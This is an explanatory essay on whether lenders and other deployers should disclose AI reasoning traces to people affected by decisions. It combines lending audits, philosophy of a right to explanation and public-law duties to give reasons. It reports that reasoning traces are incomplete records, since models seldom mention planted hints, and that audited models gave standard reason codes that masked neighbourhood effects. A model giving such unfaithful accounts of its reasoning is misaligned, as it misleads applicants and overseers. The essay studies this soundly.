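# Should AI systems disclose their reasoning to the people affected by their decisions?

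## Decisions, explanations and reasoning traces

Disclosing AI reasoning means giving people an account of how an AI system reached a decision about them. Banks, employers, landlords, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to make or prepare such decisions. People disagree about whether the account should be everything the system wrote before giving its answer, a summary of that text, a short list of reasons, or something else.

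The question is older than language models, but they have changed it. A traditional credit scoring system adds up points for items such as occupation and past borrowing, and the lender refuses anyone whose total is too low. The system produces only a score, so somebody has to explain the refusal in words. A sample letter in the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Appendix C to Part 1002* tells the applicant that a system assigned numerical values to the items in the application, that the total was too low, and that the applicant scored badly on, for example, "type of occupation". Many current language models, by contrast, write paragraphs of what reads like reasons before they give an answer.

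Much of the evidence comes from lending. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the use of opaque machine-learning models in credit decisions in the United States, where lenders must state their principal reasons for a refusal. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) puts AI adoption among lenders at 38% in 2024, with 63% of adopters relying on outside suppliers. That adoption figure covers all kinds of AI, not just language models. In October, the PYMNTS trade-press article *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reported that AI tools now score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often at banks that have not updated their rules.

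### How a model gets from a question to a refusal

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each new token depends on the ones before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out steps toward an answer before giving the answer. The text of these steps is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes how training produces reasoning traces. DeepSeek gave an early version of the model a template with one pair of markers for the reasoning and another for the answer. The model wrote 16 attempts at each training question, and a program scored each attempt on whether the final answer was right and whether it followed the template. The training procedure compared each score with the average of the 16 and made the better attempts more likely.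 Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew longer although the scoring did not reward length.

At that stage, the score did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound or even legible, and the traces sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, even though this slightly reduced performance. It also trained a safety scorer to check the whole response, including the trace, for harmful or biased content. So when a trace reads like careful, decent prose, this is partly because a developer rewarded that kind of prose.

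The reasoning trace is also part of the model's computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes it as working memory. In the Transformer design, which nearly all leading models share, results from later layers can reach earlier layers only through written tokens, so a long enough chain of steps has to pass through the trace. Refusing a small loan may not take a long enough chain for this to matter. People can by default read the trace, because models learn their language from human writing, but it is an incomplete record, and how incomplete is disputed. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, found that 11 models almost never mentioned planted hints unprompted.

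The deployer, the organisation that uses a model to make or guide decisions about people, turns the model's text into a decision with fairly ordinary software. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a study of discrimination by language-model agents, prompts the model to act as a loan underwriting assistant that must decide whether to approve an application and choose an interest tier from 1 to 5. One version of the prompt adds only "Decide directly." Another adds a sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning first. If a model does not write out reasoning by default, one line of the deployer's prompt can therefore determine whether any written reasoning exists.

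*Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) describes the simplest arrangement, in which one model reads the application and a fixed policy guide and returns a decision, with no outside look-up and no explicit check that the file is complete. This arrangement can miss a violation when the decisive fact is not stated in the file and has to be worked out. In the audit by Agarwal and colleagues, the model gave its decision on one line and the reason codes on another, and a script extracted both. A lender's software can do the same and then send the letter. However, no applicant is refused until the lender acts on the model's output, and the lender may first apply score thresholds, policy rules or a human check, none of which the trace covers.

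The deployer may not have the trace. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. OpenAI bills the deployer for these tokens but does not return the text, partly to keep competitors from training on it, and offers an optional summary instead. A lender that runs an openly released model such as DeepSeek-R1 on its own machines has the full trace.

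### An invented refusal

In a hypothetical case, a lender in an EU country uses a language-model agent (a model that can open files and operate other software) to handle its small personal loans. An applicant asks for 8,000 euros. The agent reads the application form, the lender's policy, a credit report and a letter from the applicant's employer. It then writes a trace and outputs a refusal. The lender's software sends the refusal letter the same afternoon, and no employee looks at the file. The trace mentions two late payments, seven months in the current job, a doubt about whether the employer's letter is genuine, and the applicant's postcode.

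The lender could send this applicant at least six different things.

| What the lender could disclose | Invented sample text |
| --- | --- |
| Full reasoning trace | "Income covers the instalments. Two late payments in 14 months. Seven months in job, policy wants twelve if there are late payments. Employer's letter: address doesn't match the company register, forged? or they moved. Postcode is a high-default area. On balance, refuse." |
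| Reasoning summary | "The model considered payment history and employment, noted an inconsistency in a document, and concluded that the risk was too high." |
| Post-hoc explanation | "Late payments: 45% of the refusal. Time in current job: 35%. Employer's letter: 15%. Postcode: 5%." |
| Reason codes | "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others. Length of employment. Unable to verify employment." |
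| General rule | "We do not lend more than 5,000 euros to applicants with a late payment in the past two years and less than twelve months in their current job." |
| Counterfactual explanation | "We would have approved the loan if you had been in your current job for twelve months." |

Any of these could go into a statement of reasons, the formal document in which a decision-maker gives its reasons to the person concerned. They come from different sources, and the postcode appears only in the trace and the post-hoc explanation.

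The model produces the trace before the decision. A reasoning summary is shorter than the trace, and a second model usually writes it. The summary can still be longer than the answer. In OpenAI's example, the model answers a question about the capital of France in one short sentence, and the summary is several sentences about keeping the answer brief while perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm. In the invented case, the summary omits the postcode, and its reader cannot tell.

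A post-hoc explanation is produced after the decision, typically by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of a report that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. Such numbers are less reliable than they look. Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A common method splits the joint effect and assigns 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the lender had the credit-use figure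 wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Language models can also write post-hoc explanations for decisions that another model made. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tests them both at restating a ranking of factors that a standard method has computed and at inferring the ranking without that method. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) instead has the language model write its explanation while making a mortgage decision, on the grounds that feature scores are brittle and open to manipulation. An applicant who receives a fluent explanation cannot tell from the text which of these processes produced it.

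Reason codes are standard phrases from a fixed list, and the three in the table follow the CFPB's sample form. The general rule covers all applicants and may leave out what mattered for one of them. In Górski's example, a model gives income half the weight overall, but credit history decides a particular case. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. It may not help the applicant, who can't change their age on learning that a 50-year-old would have got the loan. A change the applicant can make is called recourse, which here means waiting five months.

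The postcode is the most troubling item because it often correlates with ethnicity. Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 real US mortgage applications that lenders had refused and gave four small open models two versions of each. One version included data on the actual neighbourhood, and the other substituted data from a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. For applications from mostly Hispanic areas in New York, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% with the actual data and 34.0% with the substituted data. Mistral-7B refused both versions at nearly the same rate but still tended to give more reasons when refusing applications from minority neighbourhoods. The prompts stated the neighbourhood's minority share, which a postcode alone does not, so the invented agent may not behave this way. But the models had to choose their reasons from nine standard codes,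 of which only the catch-all "Other" could have covered the neighbourhood, so an applicant whose address made the difference would most likely have been given debt or credit history as the reason.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Explaining a decision means identifying what caused it, while justifying it means showing why it was right. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) makes roughly this distinction and treats the explanation as one part of the justification.

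A lender can explain a refusal without justifying it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the US rule on refusal notices, requires a lender that uses a scoring system to name the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The lender need not describe how or why the factor counted. The invented lender could also justify its refusal without explaining it. It could write that its policy requires twelve months in the job after a late payment, that the applicant has seven, and that repayment records support the policy. All of that might be true and reasonable even though the agent might have approved the same file with a different postcode.

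Górski thinks borrowers need justification above all, and draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone came to a conclusion) and the context of justification (how they defend it). People expect a judge to give the facts, the legal provisions and an argument that connects them, not a record of firing neurons or of where the judge's mind wandered during the hearing. Górski complains that technical explanations of AI systems tend to describe the system's internal workings, which are the equivalent of the judge's neurons.

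This seems right about tables of weights, which few borrowers can use, but it is less convincing about causes in general. If the postcode tipped the invented refusal, a sound argument from the job-tenure rule would hide the one fact that the applicant could take to court. Górski also says that a causal explanation can provide evidence of discrimination. Someone who suspects discrimination needs to know the cause, whereas someone who thinks the twelve-month rule is unfair needs the lender's defence of it. People can confuse the two when they read a reasoning trace, because it is written as a justification ("on balance, refuse") but they tend to read it as a record of causes.

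### Affected persons and users

Much public argument about showing or hiding reasoning concerns chatbots, where the person who types the question also reads the answer. That person is a user, someone who operates the AI system or types requests to it. The applicant in the invented case is an affected person, someone the decision is about, and never uses the system. The user, if there is one, is whoever runs the agent at the lender. Displaying every trace in a chatbot would not help this applicant, and the lender could still state its reasons if the developer hid every trace.

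EU law already separates these roles. Article 86 of the AI Act, which Górski quotes in full, gives the "affected person" a right to explanations and places the duty to provide them on the deployer. On Górski's reading, a separate directive replaces Article 86 for consumer credit. The developer, the company that built the model, has no direct dealings with the applicant.

A court or a regulator may also want to see the reasoning. A court that hears the applicant's claim needs the record of one refusal, while a regulator needs many records, because a pattern like the one Agarwal and colleagues found shows up only across hundreds of paired files, so no applicant could notice it from a letter.

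Each party also has only part of the relevant information. If the hypothetical lender rents its model from a company that withholds traces, the developer has the reasoning text, the lender has the policy and the credit file, and neither knows whether the employer's letter is genuine. The applicant may know that the employer moved offices in the spring, which would explain the address, but has no reason to mention it unless the lender tells them the letter was a problem.

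## Whether people are owed reasons

The applicant in the invented case would be better off knowing that the agent doubted the employer's letter, but that alone does not oblige the lender to tell them. People could benefit from much information that nobody has to give them, and producing reasons places some burden on the decision-maker. Anyone defending a right to explanation has to show that the benefit is important enough, and the burden small enough, to justify requiring reasons from a decision-maker who would rather say nothing.

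### The argument from self-advocacy

Much of the recent debate responds to *The Right to Explanation* (2022) by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. One of its examples is IMPACT, a system that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The city used its scores in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. The argument also applies beyond software. In Kafka's *The Trial*, officials arrest and eventually execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge, and he has much the same complaint as the teachers.

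Vredenburgh adopts T. M. Scanlon's account of rights, in which a right limits a decision-maker's discretion. The limit must protect an important, widespread interest that is under threat, and must do so better than the alternatives would. The burden it imposes must also be tolerable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the arrangement.

The interest here is informed self-advocacy, which covers three abilities. People need to be able to influence the rules by telling decision-makers what matters to them (representation), adjust their conduct to existing rules (agency), and get mistakes and unfairness corrected afterwards (accountability). The refused applicant could use all three. They might object that a twelve-month rule penalises people who leave a bad job for a better one. They might wait five months and apply again, or send the lender proof that the employer has moved.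 The abilities also support each other. Planning around a rule for five months makes little sense if the lender may then misapply it and nobody can make the lender correct the mistake.

The threat comes from opacity in institutions that are hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, some people have the authority to make and apply rules, and knowledge of the rules and the facts is spread among many others. Vredenburgh counts an institution as non-voluntary if it unavoidably exercises coercive or manipulative power, or if it distributes goods that people can't reasonably do without.

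This premise is somewhat weaker in the loan case, because nobody has to borrow 8,000 euros from this particular lender and the applicant can try another one. But if the other lenders rent the same model or rely on the same credit report, the applicant may be refused again and still not know why. Vredenburgh allows for such differences, holding that personalised reasons matter more in a society where poorer people need credit to get an education, and less in one where the government makes banks use several different scoring models.

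Another claim is that people need explanations, not just evidence that something went wrong. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. Every application involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, and his father filed a discrimination complaint. This evidence was enough for a complaint without any explanation from the employers, but Behm's father was a retired lawyer. Vredenburgh thinks most people in Behm's position would not have complained, because someone who learns that a score counted against them usually can't tell what the employer takes the score to measure, or whether it is a good measure of that.

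On this view, they need an explanation in terms of rules rather than a history of the particular decision. A normative explanation states the relevant rule and the main reasons for having or applying it, which helps people argue about the rule and challenge its application. A causal explanation states the rule and general facts about what produces the outcome the rule rewards, such as what tends to make people repay their loans, which helps them plan.

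The invented lender would therefore have to give the applicant its general rule on late payments and time in the job. It would also have to explain why it thinks a short time in the job matters after a late payment, and what people in that position can generally do to become better risks. It would not have to disclose the reasoning trace.

Vredenburgh's remaining problem is cost. Explanations abstract enough to be cheap may not help anyone, but tailoring them to each applicant may cost too much. She proposes keeping them abstract and giving people free experts who can help them use the information. The lender then needs to know only its own rules, and laws in several fields already require about that much. The experts are modeled on welfare caseworkers. After Indiana automated its welfare eligibility process, people received notices that said "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker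 who could tell them which signature was missing. An expert who sees many refusals may also notice a pattern that no single applicant could.

Knowing a system's general rules can be enough to expose an error. The Australian government used an algorithm that spread welfare claimants' yearly income evenly over the year and sent debt notices to people who had earned most of their income in a few months. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could correct mistakes without knowing how the system had handled their own file.

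The doubt about the employer's letter is a different problem, because the applicant couldn't learn of it from the lender's general rules. Vredenburgh does say that a normative explanation covers why a rule applied in the case at hand, which might include the letter. Still, the theory seems weakest where the mistake concerns one person's facts.

It is also unclear how far a language-model agent follows rules. The invented agent, for example, considered a postcode that the lender's policy does not mention. For opaque models, Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model with explicit rules and testing whether the two agree on new inputs, but concedes that a simplified model can give people an illusion of understanding. The right forbids opaque procedures for high-stakes decisions that impose harms or distribute entitlements if people have no chance to learn how to conform to the rules.

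### Planning, respect and error correction

Another argument starts from what people need to run their own lives. *Explanation and Agency* (Jongepier and Keymolen, 2022) bases the right to an explanation on deliberative agency, the ability to reach judgments and to make and carry out plans for one's own reasons. This ability depends on knowledge. For example, someone choosing between a train and a plane to Amsterdam can't deliberate without some idea of what each costs and how long it takes.

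Nobody is owed all the knowledge that would help them plan, so Jongepier and Keymolen add two conditions. Some person or institution must be responsible for what the person doesn't know, and not knowing it must affect something important to them. Most people know little about Higgs particles, but nobody is to blame for that. A driver who hasn't heard that a roundabout is closed suffers only a trivial loss. A patient who has surgery without being told the chances of full recovery has a real complaint against an identifiable hospital. The loan applicant can hold the lender responsible, because the lender has the file. Whether the applicant's loss is trivial depends on what the 8,000 euros were for, since a car needed for work matters more than a holiday.

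On this account, it makes no moral difference whether a machine or a human decided. A patient suffers the same wrong when an overworked doctor phones to announce heart surgery without giving reasons as when an opaque diagnostic system makes the decision. Jongepier and Keymolen add that the duty to give reasons always falls on people, because somebody chose to delegate the decision. For example, the US Congress summoned Mark Zuckerberg, rather than Facebook's algorithm, to testify.

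The question "why?" can mean "how come?" or "what for?". A man who orders the vegetarian dish might answer the first by saying that his parents were vegetarians, and the second by saying that eating less meat reduces emissions. Jongepier and Keymolen think that when someone fires us or leaves us, we mostly want the second kind of answer, and that an explanation about habits or brain activity would not be enough.

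Withholding reasons may also be disrespectful in itself. Jongepier and Keymolen compare it with lying. In Kant's example, a borrower promises to repay money but doesn't intend to. The lender thinks they are making a loan but is in fact making a gift, which they never chose to do. The borrower has treated the lender as a thing to be managed. Following the philosopher Rae Langton, Jongepier and Keymolen extend this to cases where someone merely fails to tell the whole truth.

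In the invented case, the lender leaves the applicant with a false impression. An applicant who reads only that "the risk was too high" might spend five months paying off a credit card that had nothing to do with the refusal. The analogy with lying is weaker when the lender says nothing, because an applicant who knows they were given no reasons is ignorant but hasn't been deceived.

A more practical argument for giving people reasons is that it helps correct errors. Decision-makers get facts wrong, and the person affected is often the only one who can tell them so. This argument does not depend on any particular view of autonomy or respect, but it would allow a lender to stop giving explanations if they turned out not to reduce errors.

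### How the ground shapes the explanation

These grounds lead to different explanations, even though they may seem to support the same duty. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) shows this for courts that use AI to assist judges. It takes four theories of why litigants should be able to contest a decision and works out what each implies for two practical choices.

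One choice is between general and specific explanations. ADELE, a system that analyses case law for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, gives users a general account of how it makes predictions but cannot explain how it reached a particular one. INACIA, a Brazilian system built on a language model, sorts cases by their legal merits and gives specific reasons for each classification. The other choice is whether to require faithful explanations, which reflect what actually produced the output, or accept ones that are only plausible.

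A law-and-economics approach, which Metikoš and van Domselaar take from Richard Posner, aims to minimise the sum of what wrong decisions cost society and what the procedure costs to run. On this view, explanations are worth giving if they prevent more harm than they cost. Explanations that misrepresent how the system reached its decision prevent little harm, because they may lead litigants to contest factors that barely mattered. In small cases, such as minor traffic violations, the court might reasonably give no explanation.

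Ronald Dworkin rejected that kind of bargain. He held that someone with the law on their side is entitled to win even if society as a whole loses by it, and that a wrong judgment does them a moral harm that savings elsewhere cannot offset. (He did not think anyone has a right to the most accurate procedure possible, and left democracies to decide how much to spend on accuracy.) This approach supports specific and faithful explanations, since litigants need them to find errors in their own cases.

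Dignitarian theories hold that the procedure is valuable in itself because it treats litigants as rational agents who can argue about their own case. Metikoš and van Domselaar argue that a plausible explanation is enough for that purpose. Górski's point about judges applies here too, because litigants contest the reasons a judge gives, not the thoughts behind them. Relational theories start from people's dependence on how others treat them, so what matters is whether the authority listened and showed respect. An explanation must therefore be understandable above all, and again it need not be faithful.

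The table sets these results beside Vredenburgh's and applies them to the invented loan.

| Ground | General or specific? | Faithful or plausible? | What the loan applicant would get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informed self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | General, with an expert's help | True, but possibly simplified | The twelve-month rule and the case for it |
| Lowest total cost of errors and procedure | Specific, if worth the cost | Faithful, if worth the cost | The doubt about the letter, if telling applicants prevents enough wrong refusals |
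| Right to a correct outcome | Specific | Faithful | The postcode, if it made the difference |
| Respect for a rational agent | Specific | Plausible is enough | A reason that fits the file and that they can dispute, such as seven months in the job |
| Respectful relations | Specific and easy to understand | Plausible is enough | The same reason in plain words, and a chance to reply |

Metikoš and van Domselaar do not accept the last two results as they stand. They object that a court could give a litigant a friendly explanation that had nothing to do with how the system worked, and the litigant would feel heard while the error remained. They keep the relational theory because it takes account of how much money, time and expertise real litigants have, but add that litigants must be able to contest errors effectively. They conclude that explanations should be specific and faithful.

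This conclusion needs qualifying when applied to lending. Dworkin's argument begins with a legal entitlement, and the applicant has none to the 8,000 euros. They do have a claim not to be refused because of their ethnicity, so the argument applies more easily to the postcode than to the letter. The preference for specific explanations also partly reflects the setting, since a litigant is arguing about one case that is already before the court. An applicant who only wants to know when to try again may find the lender's general rule more useful.

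### Whether opaque systems have reasons to give

Even if people have good grounds for wanting explanations, the decision-maker may be unable to provide them. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations would help people check decisions for fairness, pursue their own goals and judge whether a system harms society. The difficulty is that, to do this, an explanation must at least identify a factor without which the decision would have gone the other way.

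Knowing which factor decided the outcome often isn't enough. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage and says the applicant's lack of a long-term loan history made the difference. The applicant may reasonably wonder why loan history counts. It might indicate how responsibly people use credit, or it might just be correlated with wealth, in which case the bank is in effect turning people away for not being rich. The applicant can't tell which without knowing why the bank uses loan history.

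Taylor sees several obstacles to meeting this demand. Engineers may not be able to find the factors that made a difference in a complex model. Even if an ideal observer could find them, that wouldn't help the actual people who need explanations. A model may also have no reasons for its decisions, just as a cloud has no reasons for raining. Finally, a serious right to an explanation would require far more scrutiny than actuaries and bank managers ever faced, and so an overhaul of banking, medicine, policing and much else. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes, so that consistently favouring the rich would be enough reason to object to a system, however it reached its decisions.

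The engineering problem is easier for the loan agent than for the hardest cases, because the lender can test what affected the decision without understanding the model's internals. It can rerun the same file with a different postcode, much as Agarwal and colleagues did, or with a letter that shows the registered address. The lender would have to repeat the test, since a language model can give different answers to the same input, and the test could miss factors that matter only in combination.

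The reasons given for a decision need not be the model's own. Somebody at the lender wrote the twelve-month rule and can defend it. Taylor grants that a system may reflect the reasons of the company that uses it, but objects that companies usually hide those reasons too. However, companies choose to hide them, and a right to explanation could require them to disclose them.

The postcode is a harder case. If nobody at the lender decided that postcodes should count, the lender can name the postcode as a cause of its decision but not as a reason for it, and it owes the applicant a new decision. A duty to explain might still be useful, because the lender would discover that it could not justify using the postcode.

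Taylor's worry about an overhaul has less force if, as Jongepier and Keymolen think, human decision-makers owed explanations all along. Outcomes are also a poor substitute for explanations in some cases. Looking at outcomes would show that a lender refuses too many people from one area, but it would not help an applicant whose employer had moved offices. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve the various purposes of explanation.

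### Loans, hiring and the limits of a general right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The loan case gives some support to all three objections. If the lender checked doubtful letters with the employer before refusing anyone, applicants would have less need to be told about the doubt. Taylor's obstacles give some reason to think the right is unfeasible. And if the agent discriminates by postcode, a right held by individual applicants is poorly targeted, because no single applicant can see the pattern.

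But Vredenburgh's right is already less general than its name suggests. It does not apply when the stakes are low, and it requires less when an institution distributes benefits than when it imposes harms. So part of the disagreement is about whether a duty with this many conditions should be called a right.

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) raise a more specific objection. They argue that an explanation can serve self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that someone can check it independently. In what they call open-ended decision environments, nobody can set the criteria in advance and the decision-maker has to discover them. They argue that reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy in these environments, for humans as well as AI systems. A general duty to give substantial explanations would then make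 decisions systematically worse, so the interest in self-advocacy cannot support such a duty by itself. When people are still owed a substantial explanation, the grounds are legality, fairness and trust.

The hypothetical loan decision looks like the opposite of an open-ended one. The lender wants to be repaid, everyone can later see whether it was, and its policy sets the main criteria in advance. The lender can truthfully say that it counted two late payments and seven months in the job, and the applicant can check both against a credit report and an employment contract. Giving these reasons doesn't make the decision less accurate, because the lender would have applied the same policy anyway.

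A lender may instead let a model search hundreds of variables for anything that predicts default. The goal is then fixed, but the criteria come from the model's search. A short list of reasons will leave most of them out, and an applicant may have no way to check the rest.

In another invented case, an employer needs someone to lead a new team and advertises for a degree and five years' experience. During the interviews, the employer learns that one candidate once rescued a failing project, and realises that this is what the team needs. A truthful explanation of why the other candidates were rejected would rest on a comparison that nobody had planned and that they can't check. The employer could make its reasons checkable by scoring every candidate on a fixed form, but then it couldn't take the rescued project into account, so the trade-off seems real in this case.

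Much actual hiring is not open-ended in this way. The tests Behm took produced a grade, presumably by a scoring method settled before he applied. An employer could explain such a test, and say why it thinks the grade matters, without choosing worse staff. Automated screening at the start of a hiring process may be as closed as any loan rule, and it is also the stage where a candidate is least likely to meet a person who could explain the result.

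*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) cites four studies that found no clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy in AI models. This counts against the claim that explanations always reduce accuracy. It is a weaker reply to Cordasco and Véliz, because researchers can measure accuracy only where they already know the right answers, and in an open-ended decision, part of the task is to work out what a right answer would be.

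Vredenburgh also expects less explanation in hiring than in lending, but for a different reason. A single employer's decision matters less to an applicant than a credit decision does, so it may be enough to require a justification once there is evidence of discrimination, as US law does. That seems plausible for one rejection. But Behm was rejected everywhere he applied, and every application involved a personality test, so the tests together mattered much more than any one job.

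Who should get the explanation also depends on why it is owed. If the lender owes reasons so that applicants can advocate for themselves, it owes them to the applicant, but if the purpose is fairness, it might do better to give them to someone who can compare thousands of files.

### Whether better outcomes require explanations

Many opponents of explanation requirements care about results. Alex London, writing about medicine in 2019, argued that a less accurate system leaves diseases undetected, and that doctors often can't explain why a treatment works anyway. If that is right, a hospital should use the most accurate system it can get, even if it is opaque. Buijsman agrees that results matter but disputes the conclusion, because the final decisions have to be right, and in high-risk settings a person usually comes between the system's output and the decision.

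People are bad at using accurate advice. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), which Buijsman cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw the answer of an AI system that was right 86% of the time, and could then change their own answer. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a group without AI, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. People can also rely too much on AI. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates. Recruiters given an AI system with 85% accuracy did worse than those given one with 75% accuracy, and spent less time on the task.

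These results show that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, but they do not show that explanations would help, and the evidence for that is thin. Buijsman concedes that in most experiments, giving people feature scores or counterfactual explanations made little or no difference to their performance. The proposed reason is that these explanations did not explain the system, since people who received them were no better at predicting what it would do. In a few studies, people relied less on wrong answers when researchers designed explanations that made the system's answers easier to check. In another study, participants who solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot and saw only its answers kept trusting it after it became less accurate. Explanations seemed to reduce that risk.

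None of this applies to the invented refusal, because no employee looked at the file. But Buijsman's second argument, about correcting mistakes afterwards, fits the case well. Someone who accepts the facts in a decision may still reject the reasoning, and they cannot challenge reasoning they haven't seen. The lender's figures on the agent's overall accuracy would not help the applicant discover that the agent had misread a change of address. If the lender mentions the letter, it may gain a reliable borrower and learn that its agent treats every office move as a possible forgery.

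Buijsman acknowledges that there is no outcome-based case against an opaque system if it produces better results despite all these problems. The argument also supports explanations only where they lead to corrections, so a lender could give no explanation if applicants hardly ever replied.

Buijsman advises changing what the AI system does so that it never has to explain a refusal. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) describe a health insurance company that uses AI to screen claims and automatically pays those that score high. Each remaining claim goes to an employee, who is told only that the case is complicated and assesses it without AI. Anyone whose claim fails can get reasons from the person who rejected it.

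The invented lender could do the same. The agent would approve the easy applications, and an employee who had not seen the trace would decide the others. This would take some staff time, and so give up part of the saving that presumably led the lender to automate refusals. The employees' decisions might also be less independent than they look, since employees would soon work out that they only get files the agent did not approve.

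### Asking for a justification instead

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu point out in *Justifiability and AI* that critics say post-hoc explanations of opaque models merely rationalise their outputs. One response is to ask whether anyone can show that a model's decision is correct, instead of asking how the model reached it. A decision is justifiable in this sense if the people concerned can come to understand what makes it right. According to a 2026 version of this proposal, every good reason for wanting transparency is really a reason for wanting justifiability.

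The argument is that models often rely on proxies, features that merely correlate with what matters. If the applicant learns that the postcode counted, they know which proxy affected the decision, but not what it was a proxy for or whether the refusal was right. Under the proposed design, one model makes the decision and a second writes an argument for it from the evidence and the relevant standards. The written argument need not reflect how the first model reached its decision. If the argument is bad, the person using the system has a reason to reject the decision.

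This goes further than Górski's preference for justification, because it claims to cover planning and fairness as well. But a justification helps people to plan only if the lender's later decisions follow it. Suppose the second model justifies the refusal by the twelve-month rule, but the first model refused because of the postcode. The applicant waits five months, applies again from the same address, and is refused again with another respectable argument.

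The lender's agent might also act unfairly by enforcing the twelve-month rule in one postcode and overlooking it in another. Each refusal letter would cite a real policy and apply it correctly, so no single letter would reveal the unfairness. Defenders of justifiability reply that transparency about a single decision would not reveal it either, and that the remedy is to audit many decisions for consistency.

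They are right that it takes many files to establish a pattern, but someone has to suspect it first. A friend's remark about a red score gave Behm's family reason to suspect one, and a mention of the postcode could do so for the loan applicant.

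## How public law makes decision-makers give reasons

Public authorities had to give reasons for their decisions long before they used AI. Courts have had decades to work out which officials owe reasons, how much they must say, and what happens when the stated reasons are not the real ones. These rules bind public bodies, so the private lender in the invented case need not follow them. But if a public lender had refused the 8,000-euro loan, a court would have to apply law that judges developed for human officials to the reasoning trace.

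### Who owes reasons, and to whom

The European Union has a broad written duty to give reasons. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU legal acts, including both general regulations and decisions about a single company, to state their reasons. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the Union's administration to give reasons for its decisions. It also entitles people to see their own file and to have a hearing before an individual measure that would harm them is taken.

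Article 41 addresses the EU's own institutions, and national authorities mostly follow national law. *Reasoned Administration* (Mashaw, 2007), a comparison of EU and US law, describes one of the exceptions. In 1987 the EU's Court of Justice required French authorities to give reasons for refusing to recognise a Belgian football trainer's diploma. The trainer had a treaty right to work in another member state, and needed the reasons to judge whether it was worth going to court.

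US law mostly ties reasons to hearings and court review. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which concerned people about to lose their welfare benefits, the Supreme Court held that the decision must rest on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing. To show this, the decision-maker should state the reasons and the evidence relied on, but need not write a full opinion. *Mathews v. Eldridge* later made the required procedure depend on the importance of the person's interest, how much the procedure would reduce the risk of error, and the burden it would place on the government.

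These constitutional protections cover only life, liberty and property. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a state college did not have to tell a teacher on a one-year contract why it would not rehire him. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, writing that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist". The Administrative Procedure Act fills part of this gap by requiring federal agencies to state their grounds when they deny certain written applications.

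English public authorities have no general common-law duty to give reasons, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017). Legislation requires reasons for particular decisions, such as refusals of planning permission, and judges require them in other cases where fairness demands it. In *Doody*, for example, the Home Secretary had set the minimum time that prisoners serving life for murder would spend in prison before the Parole Board considered their cases. A prisoner who knew only the length of that period had almost no way to find out whether the Home Secretary had made a legal error, so the judges required reasons.

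UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* on the Dover judgment raises the difficulty that if officials owe reasons so that courts can supervise them, they should owe reasons for every decision a court can review, which is nearly all of them. The Supreme Court answered mostly on practical grounds. The written rules had developed piecemeal, and judges should fill the gaps only where the case for doing so is particularly strong.

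India's Supreme Court went further in *Kranti Associates v. Masood Ahmed Khan* (2010), after a national consumer tribunal had dismissed a case in a few lines. The court sent the case back and listed principles for future cases. Under these principles, administrative bodies as well as tribunals must record reasons when they decide against someone's interests, and "rubber-stamp reasons" do not count.

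Whether the loan applicant is entitled to reasons would therefore depend on the country. In India, they probably would be under *Kranti*. The US Constitution would probably not entitle them to reasons unless a statute entitled qualified applicants to a loan. An English court would first look for a statutory duty to give reasons, and then ask whether fairness required them.

### How much they have to say

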